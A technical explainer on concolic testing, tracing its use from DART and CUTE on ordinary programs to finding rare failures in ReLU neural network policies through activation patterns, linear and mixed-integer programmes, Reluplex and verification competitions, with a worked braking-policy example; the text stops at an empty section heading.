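# Combining concrete runs and symbolic analysis to find rare failures in neural network policies

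## What is searched for, and why combine concrete runs with symbolic analysis?

Concolic testing alternates between running a program and reasoning about it. The tester runs the program on an actual input, records the conditions that the input met, and gives an altered version of them to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints or reports that none exist. Any values it finds become the next input. Researchers developed the method for ordinary software around 2005 and later adapted it to neural networks. In both settings, it helps find failures that occur on so few inputs that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal them.

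A policy is a function, in this case a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. In a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, the policy turns a list of numbers from the sensors (distances, brightness of the floor, speed of the wheels) into a command for the motors. Suppose the owner requires that the robot never drive off the top of the stairs, but it does so only when low sunlight falls on a dark carpet at the edge of the landing and the robot approaches at a shallow angle. A sensor reading or starting situation on which the policy breaks a stated requirement is a failure input. A failure is rare if its failure inputs are so improbable that random testing is unlikely to draw one.

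How rare a failure is depends on where the inputs come from. In a house with a dark carpet and a west-facing landing, the same fall could happen every week. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) says a main reason to care about rare failures is that they can become much more likely when the conditions of use change.

A search also needs an oracle, which is the rule for what counts as a failure, for instance "a wheel has passed the edge of the top step". A stricter oracle might also count a machine that stops in front of a black rug, and the number of failures would rise without any change in the machine. A search usually begins from a seed input, a concrete input that is already available, such as sensor readings from an afternoon when nothing went wrong.

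### What random testing misses

The simplest search draws inputs at random and applies the oracle to each result. Let $p$ be the probability that a single draw is a failure input, and let the draws be independent. The expected number of draws $E$ up to the first failure satisfies $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, because the tester always spends one draw and, with probability $1-p$, is then back at the start. Hence $E = 1/p$. The probability that $N$ draws all miss is

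$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If a failure has probability $p$ = one in a million per draw, the chance of missing it completely in a million draws is about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly $3/p$ draws, or three million in this case.

The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from tests without failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that we need at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes (complete trials of the agent) to be confident that its failure rate is below $\epsilon$. They imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that its car is worth deploying.

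They measured failure rates on a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, the agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula above, a 95% chance of seeing even one fall takes about 330,000 random episodes, more than the agent was trained on. Across five such agents, the expected number of random episodes needed to find a first failure ranged from 60,000 to 180,000.

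Ordinary programs can be much harder to test with random inputs. If a program reads a 32-bit integer and takes a certain branch only when the integer equals 10, a random input has a 1 in $2^{32}$ chance of reaching that branch, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. This example comes from *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005), which introduced a tool for "directed automated random testing" of C programs.

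### A program with one rarely taken branch

The DART paper explains its method on a function of two integers, which in simplified notation looks like this:

```
h(x, y):
    if x ≠ y:
        if 2·x = x + 10:
            crash
    return 0
```

Concrete execution runs the program normally, on two numbers supplied by the tester, who observes the result. Symbolic execution leaves $x$ and $y$ as unknowns. It follows the program's code and records, for every path, the conditions an input must meet to take that path. The conjunction of these conditions is the path condition. The function `h` has three paths, and the one that crashes has the path condition $x \neq y$ and $2x = x + 10$.

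Concolic testing reaches the crash as follows:

1. Run the function on random values. In the paper these are $x$ = 269,167,349 and $y$ = 889,801,541. The first test succeeds, the second fails, and nothing crashes.
2. Record the path condition of that run: $x \neq y$ and $2x \neq x + 10$.
3. Negate the last branch and keep the rest: $x \neq y$ and $2x = x + 10$.
4. Solve. The solver returns $x = 10$ and leaves $y$ as it was.
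5. Run the function again on the new values. It crashes.

Two runs achieve what would take random testing billions of draws, because the tool extracts the second condition from the program and random testing does not use it.

### Why the mixture was invented

Purely symbolic execution could also have solved `h`, but it becomes impractical as programs grow. Each conditional can split the analysis in two, so $k$ independent conditionals in a row give $2^k$ paths, which is more than a billion when $k = 30$. *CUTE* (Sen, Marinov and Agha, 2005) describes precise symbolic execution of large or complex code as computationally intractable. Each concrete run takes little compute, but nothing steers it towards behaviour that the tester has not yet seen.

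There are also operations that a solver cannot reason about at all. Godefroid (2012) gives the example of a program that fails when $x$ equals `hash(y)`, where the hash function scrambles its argument in a way that is hard to analyze algebraically. A concrete run fixes a value of $y$ and computes the hash. If the result is 5617, the solver only has to satisfy $x = 5617$ with $y$ held constant. DART's solver handles linear constraints on integers, so DART replaces any expression outside that class with its value from the concrete run.

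The substitution can send a run down a path the tool did not predict. Godefroid and colleagues illustrate this with a program that first tests whether $x^3 > 0$. The solver cannot handle the cube, so the tool records no constraint for that test. If the first random $x$ is negative, the test fails, and the tool may next choose a positive $x$ to try to reach a crash on that branch. The new input then passes the test and takes the other branch. DART detects that the run has left the predicted path and restarts from a new random input. The errors it reports are still real despite such approximations, because DART reports a crash only after the program has crashed. It therefore avoids the spurious counterexamples of purely symbolic methods, which are reported failures that do not occur when the real system runs.

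Sen and colleagues credit Larson and Austin with an earlier combination than DART's. Larson and Austin ran a program on user-supplied inputs, then used a solver to check whether other inputs on the same path would cause a violation. DART added systematic negation of branches, which moves the search from one path to the next. CUTE extended the idea to inputs built from pointers, such as linked lists. The word "concolic", from "concrete" and "symbolic", comes from CUTE's name.

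Early tools found failures quickly in small programs. In one test, DART examined a toy air conditioner controller that receives a sequence of messages. It established in six runs that a single message can never break the controller's requirement. With two messages, the controller fails if the first is 3 (the door closes) and the second is 0 (the room becomes hot), because the cooling then stays off. DART found this failure in seven runs, while a random search, with one chance in $2^{64}$ per attempt, found nothing in hours. CUTE found two unknown bugs in SGLIB, a widely used C library, each within about a second.

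Results on larger targets were more mixed. DART crashed 65% of the roughly 600 externally visible functions of oSIP, a library for internet telephony, with at most 1,000 runs per function. Most of these crashes occurred because the function received a null pointer and did not check for it. The crashes were real, but the library had no specification of whether callers may pass such a pointer, so there was no oracle to determine which crashes mattered. Godefroid and colleagues concede that the severity of the findings is hard to judge, and Sen and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, also call it unclear whether some of the findings are bugs or false alarms.

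Combining concrete runs with symbolic analysis also did not eliminate the problem of too many paths. Godefroid and colleagues also tested DART on an implementation of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which two computers use to confirm each other's identity. With a realistic model of the attacker, covering all paths took 5 runs for one message, 85 for two and 6,260 for three. At four messages, DART found a known attack after 328,459 runs and 18 minutes. In a million runs on SGLIB's red-black trees, a kind of sorted data structure, CUTE exercised only 71% of the branches.

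Godefroid later stated in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* that executing all feasible paths does not scale to large, realistic programs. A search therefore has to choose which branch to negate next, as *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) notes. A poor choice can waste the entire budget, which is the time, number of runs or size of input change that the search may use. Two decades of better solvers have eased these limits, but *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still names constraint solving as the primary bottleneck and credits concolic execution with only reducing the explosion of paths.

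### Finding a failure, excluding one, and estimating its probability

Much confusion about these tools comes from mixing up three aims. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) has a notation that distinguishes them. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the input, which may be a sequence of disturbances from the environment, let $f(\mathbf{x})$ be the resulting sequence of events, and let $\psi$ be the requirement.

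Failure search, which engineers call falsification, looks for a single violation:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

For the vacuum cleaner, one fall down the stairs is enough. Verification aims at the opposite claim, that $f(\mathbf{x}) \in \psi$ for every permitted $\mathbf{x}$. This takes a proof covering all inputs, and no number of successful trials amounts to one. Probability estimation asks how often the requirement fails when inputs follow a stated distribution:

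$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the share of failures. When that share is too small for random sampling to detect, estimating it requires special methods, which Hilton studies.

Concolic testing is a form of failure search. The solver that returned $x = 10$ for the function `h` did not use any information about how often users enter 10, so the crash could happen every day or never in practice. The search can instead target the most likely failure, by maximising the probability of $\mathbf{x}$ among all violations, but this still yields one example and not a rate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) identifies this as the drawback of falsification,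 because the search tends to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the failure space unexplored.

A concolic search can, however, prove that no input causes a failure if it covers every path. The DART paper includes a function that crashes only if $x = y$ and also $y = x + 10$. The first run, on two different numbers, fails the first test. The solver then returns $x = y = 0$, and the second run passes the first test and fails the second. The one remaining path condition has no solution, so the tool stops and reports that no input reaches the crash. This conclusion is sound as long as the tool never substituted a concrete value for something its solver could not handle, and DART uses flags to record whether it did. In large programs, the search usually uses up its budget long before it has covered every path, and then a clean result applies only to the paths it tried.

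### The network in place of the program

A feed-forward neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, write the computation of neuron $l$ in layer $k$ as a weighted sum of the previous layer's values followed by an activation function:

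$$u_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + \sum_{h} w_{k-1,h,l}\, v_{k-1,h}, \qquad v_{k,l} = \max(0, u_{k,l}).$$

The weights $w$ and the bias $b$ are numbers fixed by training. The function on the right is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer omits it. In a policy with a fixed list of actions, the output layer can have one neuron per action, and the agent takes the action whose neuron has the largest value.

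Huang and colleagues give a small network with two inputs, three neurons in its first hidden layer, and all biases set to zero. The weights from the two inputs are 4 and 1 for the first neuron, 0 and −2 for the second, and −1 and 1 for the third. On the input (0, 1), the weighted sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the first and third neurons are on and the second is off. This record is the input's activation pattern. Each ReLU behaves like a conditional in a program, with one linear formula on either side of zero. A concrete run determines which formula applies at every neuron, so a solver can continue the analysis from there. Some inputs to the function `h` skipped the second of its two conditionals, but every input to a network with a thousand ReLU neurons passes through all thousand.

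## How does one run of a network become constraints a solver can use?

A tester can run a network once, record which ReLU neurons were on and which were off, and write each neuron's state as a linear condition on the input. Together, these conditions are the equivalent of a path condition in an ordinary program.

A small invented policy is enough to show the whole procedure. It decides whether a vehicle brakes, given its speed $s$ and its distance $d$ from an obstacle, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

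$$g = s - d, \qquad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g - 0.99), \qquad y = h_1 - 200\,h_2 - 0.1.$$

The quantity $g$ represents how dangerous the situation is, since it is large when the vehicle is fast and the obstacle is near. The network has two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the policy brakes when the output $y$ is positive. The policy must brake whenever $g \geq 0.5$.

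The seed input is $s = 0.8$ and $d = 0.2$. Then $g = 0.6$, so $h_1 = 0.6$. The second neuron receives $0.6 - 0.99 = -0.39$ and outputs zero. The result is $y = 0.5$, and the vehicle brakes as it should. Besides showing that this one input is safe, the run shows that $h_1$ was on and $h_2$ was off.

### A fixed pattern makes the network linear

The seed of the braking policy has the activation pattern (on, off). Once the pattern is known, the ReLUs drop out of the formula, since each one either passes on its weighted sum or contributes zero. Let $x$ be the input, and let $W_k$ and $b_k$ hold the weights and biases of hidden layer $k$. The weighted sums in the first hidden layer are $u_1 = W_1 x + b_1$. Let $D_1$ be a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each neuron of that layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The sums in the second hidden layer are then

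$$u_2 = W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Everything on the right except $x$ is a known number, so $u_2$ is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. The same substitution works for each later layer, through the output.

Each hidden neuron's on or off state therefore gives a linear inequality in $x$, and the inputs that share a pattern are exactly those that satisfy all of its inequalities, one per hidden neuron. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that these inputs form a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and that the network is linear inside it.

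In the three-neuron network from the survey by Huang and colleagues, the input (0, 1) has the pattern (on, off, on), which the weights turn into the conditions $4x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$, $-2x_2 < 0$ and $-x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$. So $x_2$ must be positive and $x_1$ must lie between $-x_2/4$ and $x_2$, which makes the region a wedge with its point at the origin. All biases in that network are zero, and *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) notes that the regions of such networks are always cones like this one. Biases shift the boundaries away from the origin, as the 0.99 does in the braking policy.

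Crossing a boundary changes the activation pattern, but *Robustness Certificates* points out that the network may compute the same linear function in the neighbouring region.

### From the seed's run to a linear programme

A linear programme is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities while making some linear quantity as small as possible. Such problems are comparatively easy to solve. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites the standard result that they can be solved in polynomial time, and good commercial solvers exist.

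Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, write the constraints with two unknowns per hidden neuron, the sum $u$ before the ReLU and the value $v$ after it. One equation ties $u$ to the values of the previous layer through the known weights and bias. The run then supplies the rest:

- if the neuron was on, $u \geq 0$ and $v = u$;
- if the neuron was off, $u < 0$ and $v = 0$.

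Linear programming software generally accepts only inequalities that include the boundary, so in practice the second line becomes $u \leq 0$. The constraints remain correct because both lines give $v = 0$ at $u = 0$.

The concrete run makes these constraints linear. Without it, the constraints must allow for two cases at each ReLU, which either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) start from this full description, run the network on the seed, and keep only the case that the seed satisfies at each ReLU. The result, which they call a convex restriction, can exclude inputs but never add any, so whatever the solver returns also solves the original problem, apart from numerical error.

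For the seed of the braking policy, the constraints are $g \geq 0$ with $h_1 = g$, and $g \leq 0.99$ with $h_2 = 0$. The output is then $y = g - 0.1$. The tester adds the two conditions for a failure, $g \geq 0.5$ (the policy has to brake) and $y \leq 0$ (it does not brake). The second condition means $g \leq 0.1$, which contradicts the first, so the solver reports that no solution exists.

That answer holds for every input with $g$ between 0 and 0.99, not only the seed. If speed and distance are uniformly distributed, these inputs make up 99.96% of those on which the policy has to brake. One linear programme has ruled out failure on all of them, so any failure must be in the remaining 0.04%.

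Studies differ on how often the seed's own region contains a failure. Bastani and colleagues searched only that region, arguing that the linearity of networks often causes adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies. On a network that reads handwritten digits, they found adversarial examples for 7.15% of the test images when each pixel could change by at most 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 1.32% for an earlier optimisation method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption about linearity by following the straight line from a real image to an adversarial one. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the line crossed more region boundaries than a comparable line in a random direction.

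The two findings are compatible because a region can contain some failures while closer or more numerous ones lie just outside it. Bastani and colleagues state that their method overestimates the distance to the nearest failure. But a search limited to the seed's pattern would classify the braking policy as safe.

### Flipping one neuron

To leave the region, the tester looks for an input that puts a chosen neuron in the opposite state. Sun and colleagues' method keeps every neuron in the earlier layers in the same state as in the run, reverses the chosen neuron, and leaves the others unspecified. The earlier layers have to stay fixed because the chosen neuron's sum is linear in the input only while their states are known. The later layers do not affect that sum. DART similarly keeps a program's branch conditions before the negated one and discards those after it.

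If this linear programme has no solution, no input with the same states in the earlier layers can flip the neuron, though an input with different states might. Sun and colleagues accept this restriction because a linear programme needs a single combination of states. Their tool, DeepConcolic, uses these flips to switch on neurons that no earlier test has switched on.

In the braking policy, $h_2$ is in the first hidden layer, so there are no earlier states to preserve. The flip replaces $g \leq 0.99$ with $g \geq 0.99$. The input that satisfies this and is nearest to the seed is $s = 0.995$ and $d = 0.005$. Running the network on this input gives $y = 0.99 - 0 - 0.1 = 0.89$, and the vehicle brakes.

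The flip produces an input at the edge of a new region, where both hidden neurons are on but the policy still behaves correctly. To find a failure, the tester must add the failure condition $y \leq 0$ to the linear programme. Since $y$ depends on every hidden neuron, the tester must also fix the state of $h_1$, which $g \geq 0.99$ already forces to be on. In a deeper network, the tester would have to choose a state for every neuron that influences the output, and a poor choice could leave the programme without a solution even though a failure exists nearby.

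With both neurons on, the output is

$$y = g - 200\,(g - 0.99) - 0.1 = 197.9 - 199\,g.$$

It falls to zero at $g = 197.9/199 \approx 0.9945$, and from there on the policy does not brake. These are the most dangerous situations it can meet, with the vehicle near its top speed and the obstacle directly ahead.

### Keeping the new input close to the old one

Many inputs satisfy $g \geq 0.9945$, and the objective of the linear programme determines which one the solver returns. The usual choice is the input nearest to the seed, where distance means the largest change in any single coordinate. This is the $L_\infty$ distance. It contains absolute values, which are not linear, but Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, show the standard way around that. One adds an unknown $\epsilon$, requires it to be at least as large as every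 change in either direction, and minimises it. The second linear programme for the braking policy is then:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } \epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad & s - d \geq 0.99, \\
& 197.9 - 199\,(s - d) \leq 0, \\
& -\epsilon \leq s - 0.8 \leq \epsilon, \\
& -\epsilon \leq d - 0.2 \leq \epsilon, \\
& 0 \leq s \leq 1, \quad 0 \leq d \leq 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

The seed has $g = 0.6$, so $g$ must rise by about 0.3945. The smallest change that does this is to raise $s$ and lower $d$ by about 0.1972 each. The solver returns $s \approx 0.9972$ and $d \approx 0.0028$.

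The distance could instead be the sum of all changes, known as $L_1$, which also becomes linear with a few extra unknowns. In this example $L_1$ would leave a tie, since $s = 1$ with $d = 0.0055$ requires the same total change. Ordinary straight-line distance would make the objective quadratic and require a different kind of solver. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* that the linear-programming engines in DeepConcolic work only with $L_\infty$.

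When testing an image classifier, the tester has no label for the new image and assumes that it should have the same label as the seed. This is reasonable only if the two images look alike, so DeepConcolic rejects any new input beyond a set distance from its reference input. The braking policy's requirement applies to every input, so a failure far from the seed counts just as much. The tester could equally well minimise $y$ itself, which would lead to $s = 1$ and $d = 0$, where $y = -1.1$ and the policy is furthest from braking.

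### Confirming the failure with a concrete run

The last step is to run the policy on the numbers that the solver returned. If someone rounds them to three decimals first, to $s = 0.997$ and $d = 0.003$, then $g$ is 0.994, $y$ is about 0.094, and the vehicle brakes. The failure has disappeared in the rounding. With four decimals and the rounding in the right direction, $s = 0.9973$ and $d = 0.0027$, the run gives:

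- $g = 0.9946$
- $h_1 = 0.9946$ and $h_2 = 0.0046$
- $y = 0.9946 - 0.92 - 0.1 = -0.0254$

The policy does not brake, although $g$ is well above 0.5, and the failure is confirmed.

A solver that looks for the nearest failure always returns a point on the boundary, where even the smallest change can remove the failure. Bastani and colleagues had this problem with images, because pixel values must be whole numbers and rounding them often removed the misclassification. To prevent this, they required the wrong label's score to exceed the others by a fixed margin. In the braking policy, rounding both inputs to three decimals changes $g$ by at most 0.001 and therefore $y$ by at most 0.199. If the tester asks for $y \leq -0.2$ instead of $y \leq 0$, the solver returns about $s = 0.9977$ and $d = 0.0023$. Rounded to 0.998 and 0.002, these still give a failure, with $y \approx -0.30$.

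Random testing would have needed far more runs. The failing inputs form a small triangle in the corner of the unit square, with two sides of length $1.1/199 \approx 0.0055$ and an area of about 0.0000153. If $s$ and $d$ are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, roughly one draw in 65,000 fails, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes nearly 200,000 draws. The combined method took two linear programmes and two concrete runs, one on the seed and one to confirm the result.

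This comparison favours the solver, because a network with two hidden neurons has very few activation patterns to try, while a realistic one has far too many to try them all. The solver's advantage is that its work on the linear programme doesn't depend on the size of the triangle where the network fails. If changing the weight of 200 made that triangle a thousand times smaller, the solver would do the same amount of work, as long as the triangle did not shrink below the precision of its arithmetic.

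### Leaving the pattern open

The braking policy is small enough to list all of its patterns:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $g < 0$ | $y = -0.1$ | none, since braking is not required |
| on | off | $0 \leq g < 0.99$ | $y = g - 0.1$ | none |
| on | on | $g \geq 0.99$ | $y = 197.9 - 199g$ | from $g \approx 0.9945$ |
| off | on | no inputs | – | – |

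The last pattern is impossible because $g$ cannot be below 0 and above 0.99 at once. Such empty patterns are normal, and *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023) uses linear programmes to detect them. If the constraints of a pattern have no solution, no input has that pattern. With the full list, the tester knows where every failure is. For larger networks, some encodings let the solver choose the pattern.

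One of these is a mixed-integer programme, which is a linear programme in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Suppose that a neuron's sum $u$ is known to lie between a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$, with $L$ negative and $U$ positive. Tjeng and colleagues introduce a binary unknown $a$, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and write

$$v \geq u, \qquad v \geq 0, \qquad v \leq U a, \qquad v \leq u - L(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

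For $a = 1$, the first and last conditions give $v = u$. For $a = 0$, the second and third give $v = 0$, and the first then requires $u \leq 0$. Engineers call this a big-M formulation because older versions used one large constant $M$ in place of the two bounds. The formulation is exact, meaning that its output always equals the network's, as *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) states. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) still encodes networks this way.

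The bounds determine which neurons need a binary unknown. Where the braking policy has to brake, $g$ lies between 0.5 and 1. The sum of $h_1$ is therefore always positive, so this neuron is always on and needs no binary unknown. The sum of $h_2$ lies between −0.49 and 0.01, so it needs one. A typical solver first ignores the whole-number condition and lets $a$ take any value from 0 to 1. In this relaxed problem, $h_2$ can be as large as $0.02\,(g - 0.5)$, and the nearest "failure" appears at $g \approx 0.633$. This counterexample is spurious because the real policy has $y \approx 0.53$ there and brakes. The solver then tries $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ separately, which gives the same two linear programmes as before.

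If the tester had computed the bounds from the whole input square, the lower bound for $h_2$ would have been −1.99. Even the seed would then count as a failure in the relaxed problem, with $y = -1.1$, so the relaxed problem would give the solver no guidance.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the same effect on real networks. One of their digit classifiers, trained to resist small changes, has 4,804 ReLUs. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, an average of only about 116 ReLUs remained undecided. In another test, which allowed changes of up to 0.1, computing the bounds without using that limit raised the mean time per image from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation shared by all images.

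The other family of encodings uses SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which accept formulas with "or" as well as "and". They can therefore encode the two cases of each ReLU directly and split the problem into those cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found that splitting on every neuron was practical only for very small networks, and designed a solver that delays splitting. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the sum and one for the output, and lets the output temporarily differ from the ReLU of the sum. It fixes these mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after fixing that neuron repeatedly (five times in their experiments).

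A network with two hidden neurons, whose output always equals its input, illustrates this. The solver must find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at zero, raises the output to 0.5, and then adjusts the hidden neurons and finally the input until all the values are consistent. It finds the input 0.5 without splitting any neurons.

Researchers have not settled which of the two encodings is better. Katz and colleagues solved eight simple queries about networks for aircraft collision avoidance with Reluplex, while a leading commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programmes finished only three, with a limit of four hours per query. Later that year, Tjeng and colleagues reported that their mixed-integer method, with its better bounds, was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification.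 In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe the successor to Reluplex, which splits cases by default but can also pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, because the two approaches often succeed on different problems. Developers still compare such tools in a yearly competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) summarise the most recent one in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

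In concolic testing, a linear programme with no solution shows only that one pattern contains no failure, so the tester moves on to the next. If an open encoding has no solution, no permitted input causes a failure, which amounts to verification. This stronger conclusion depends more heavily on the solver, because a concrete run can check a failure that the solver reports but cannot check a report that there are none. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers for speed, so its answers carry no strict guarantee, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. When Marabou finds no solution, it can sometimes supply a proof that a separate program checks, though Wu and colleagues note that this works with only some of the tool's features.

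## Why are neural networks harder to search than ordinary programs?

Programmers write most branches for a reason, and the two sides of an if-statement often do entirely different things, as in the function `h`, where one side crashed and the other returned zero. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, contrast this explicit control logic with neural networks, whose decisions are implicit in non-linear functions and many trained parameters. A network also has branches, one per ReLU, but nobody chose them. Both sides of a ReLU give zero at the boundary, so crossing it changes the slope of the output but changes the output itself very little at first. This is why the vehicle in the braking example still braked just after the tester had switched on $h_2$.

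### How many activation patterns occur

A network with $n$ ReLU neurons has $2^n$ conceivable activation patterns, which for 300 neurons is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Many of them occur for no input, like the pattern (off, on) in the braking policy. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) studies how many do occur.

For a network with one hidden layer, there is an exact answer. Each neuron switches along a flat boundary, which is a straight line if the network has two inputs. In a space of $d$ inputs, $n$ such boundaries in general position create

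$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

regions. Two lines in a plane give $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. The braking policy has only three because its two lines are parallel. A thousand neurons on two inputs give 500,501 regions, whereas $2^{1000}$ is a number with 302 digits.

In deeper networks, the boundary of a later neuron bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one. Bent boundaries can cross each other many times, and the largest possible number of patterns grows exponentially with depth. Typical networks stay far below that maximum. Hanin and Rolnick prove that if the weights and biases are random, the average number of regions per unit of input volume is at most

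$$\frac{(Tn)^d}{d!} \qquad \text{for } n \geq d.$$

The constant $T$ depends on how steeply the neurons' values change with the input and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the bound. For a network to have many patterns, a typical neuron would have to turn on and off repeatedly as the input moves, which requires very large or carefully coordinated gradients. Random weights rarely produce such gradients, and training doesn't seem to either.

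The theorem doesn't establish whether $T$ stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick measured it. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count began near $n^2/2$, the value the formula gives for two dimensions with $T = 1$, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. Training on random data did not raise it much either.

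The exponent $d$ is the part of the formula that matters most to a tester. The networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have 300 ReLUs and five inputs. With $T = 1$, the formula gives about 20 billion patterns, and checking them all at one millisecond per linear programme would take about eight months. For the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested, with 4,804 ReLUs and 784 input pixels, it gives more than $10^{900}$. Listing every pattern is therefore slow but conceivable for a policy with a few sensors, and impossible in practice for one that receives images.

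### Why there is no quick general method

A solver may be able to find the right pattern without listing the others, but probably not quickly for every network. Katz and colleagues show that deciding even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Sun and colleagues note that deciding whether any set of tests can meet a given coverage requirement is also NP-complete.

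The reason is that a small network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, every clause contains three yes-or-no variables, some of them negated, and at least one of the three must come out true. All clauses have to hold at once. Take the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big)$$

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up these values for $k$ clauses and subtracting $k - 1$ gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A second output keeps the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. For each variable $x$ it adds $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is positive everywhere between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends, and the tester requires the sum to be at most zero. An input that meets both requirements solves the puzzle, so a quick method for all ReLU networks would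 also be a quick method for 3-SAT.

The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks of this kind, half of them with no solution. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools settled all 100, although the puzzles had up to 100 variables. Two other tools solved all 50 solvable puzzles but proved none of the other 50 unsolvable. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular network can be much easier to search, especially when the tester only wants to find one failure and doesn't need to prove that none exist.

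### How Reluplex postpones the choice of pattern

Reluplex delays splitting neurons by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes. Simplex keeps a list of equations, each expressing one variable in terms of others. When a variable on the left is outside its limits, simplex swaps it with a variable on the right that can still change within its own limits, and adjusts the values. If no variable on the right can change as needed, the constraints have no solution. Reluplex uses the same swaps and adjustments to repair a neuron whose output does not match its sum.

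On the braking policy, with the failure conditions $g \geq 0.5$ and $y \leq 0$, one possible run goes like this:

1. Start with $g = 0.5$ and $h_1 = h_2 = 0$. Then $y = -0.1$, which is allowed, but $h_1$ should be 0.5.
2. Set $h_1 = 0.5$. Now $y = 0.4$, which is too large.
3. Lower $y$ to 0 by raising $h_2$ to 0.002. The sum that feeds $h_2$ is still −0.49, so these two no longer match.
4. Raise that sum to 0.002, which moves $g$ to 0.992. Now $h_1$ is too small again.
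5. Set $h_1 = 0.992$. To keep $y$ at 0, $h_2$ rises to 0.00446, and matching its sum moves $g$ to 0.99446.

Further rounds bring $g$ closer to $197.9/199$, where the failure begins, but $g$ never reaches it. After a few repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits it into on and off cases. When $h_2$ is on, the remaining problem is linear and simplex finds the exact value. The split also guards against looping. In step 3, the solver could have lowered $h_1$ instead, which would have returned it to the mismatch of step 1.

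Katz and colleagues found that many ReLUs never had to be split into cases, which made the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks manageable. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. They used Reluplex to prove, for instance, that the ACAS Xu networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

The best current tools still split neurons, but they calculate bounds first. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, bounds each neuron's output between two linear functions and passes these bounds through the layers on a graphics processor. If the bounds on the final output rule out a failure, it stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and tightens the bounds in each half.

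One set of competition problems, ReluSplitter, uses networks rewritten so that they compute the same function as the originals but the bounds leave more neurons undecided, which makes splitting harder to avoid. On a mix of original and rewritten networks, a baseline tool that calculates bounds but never splits solved 43% of the problems, while α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

### Operations that are not linear

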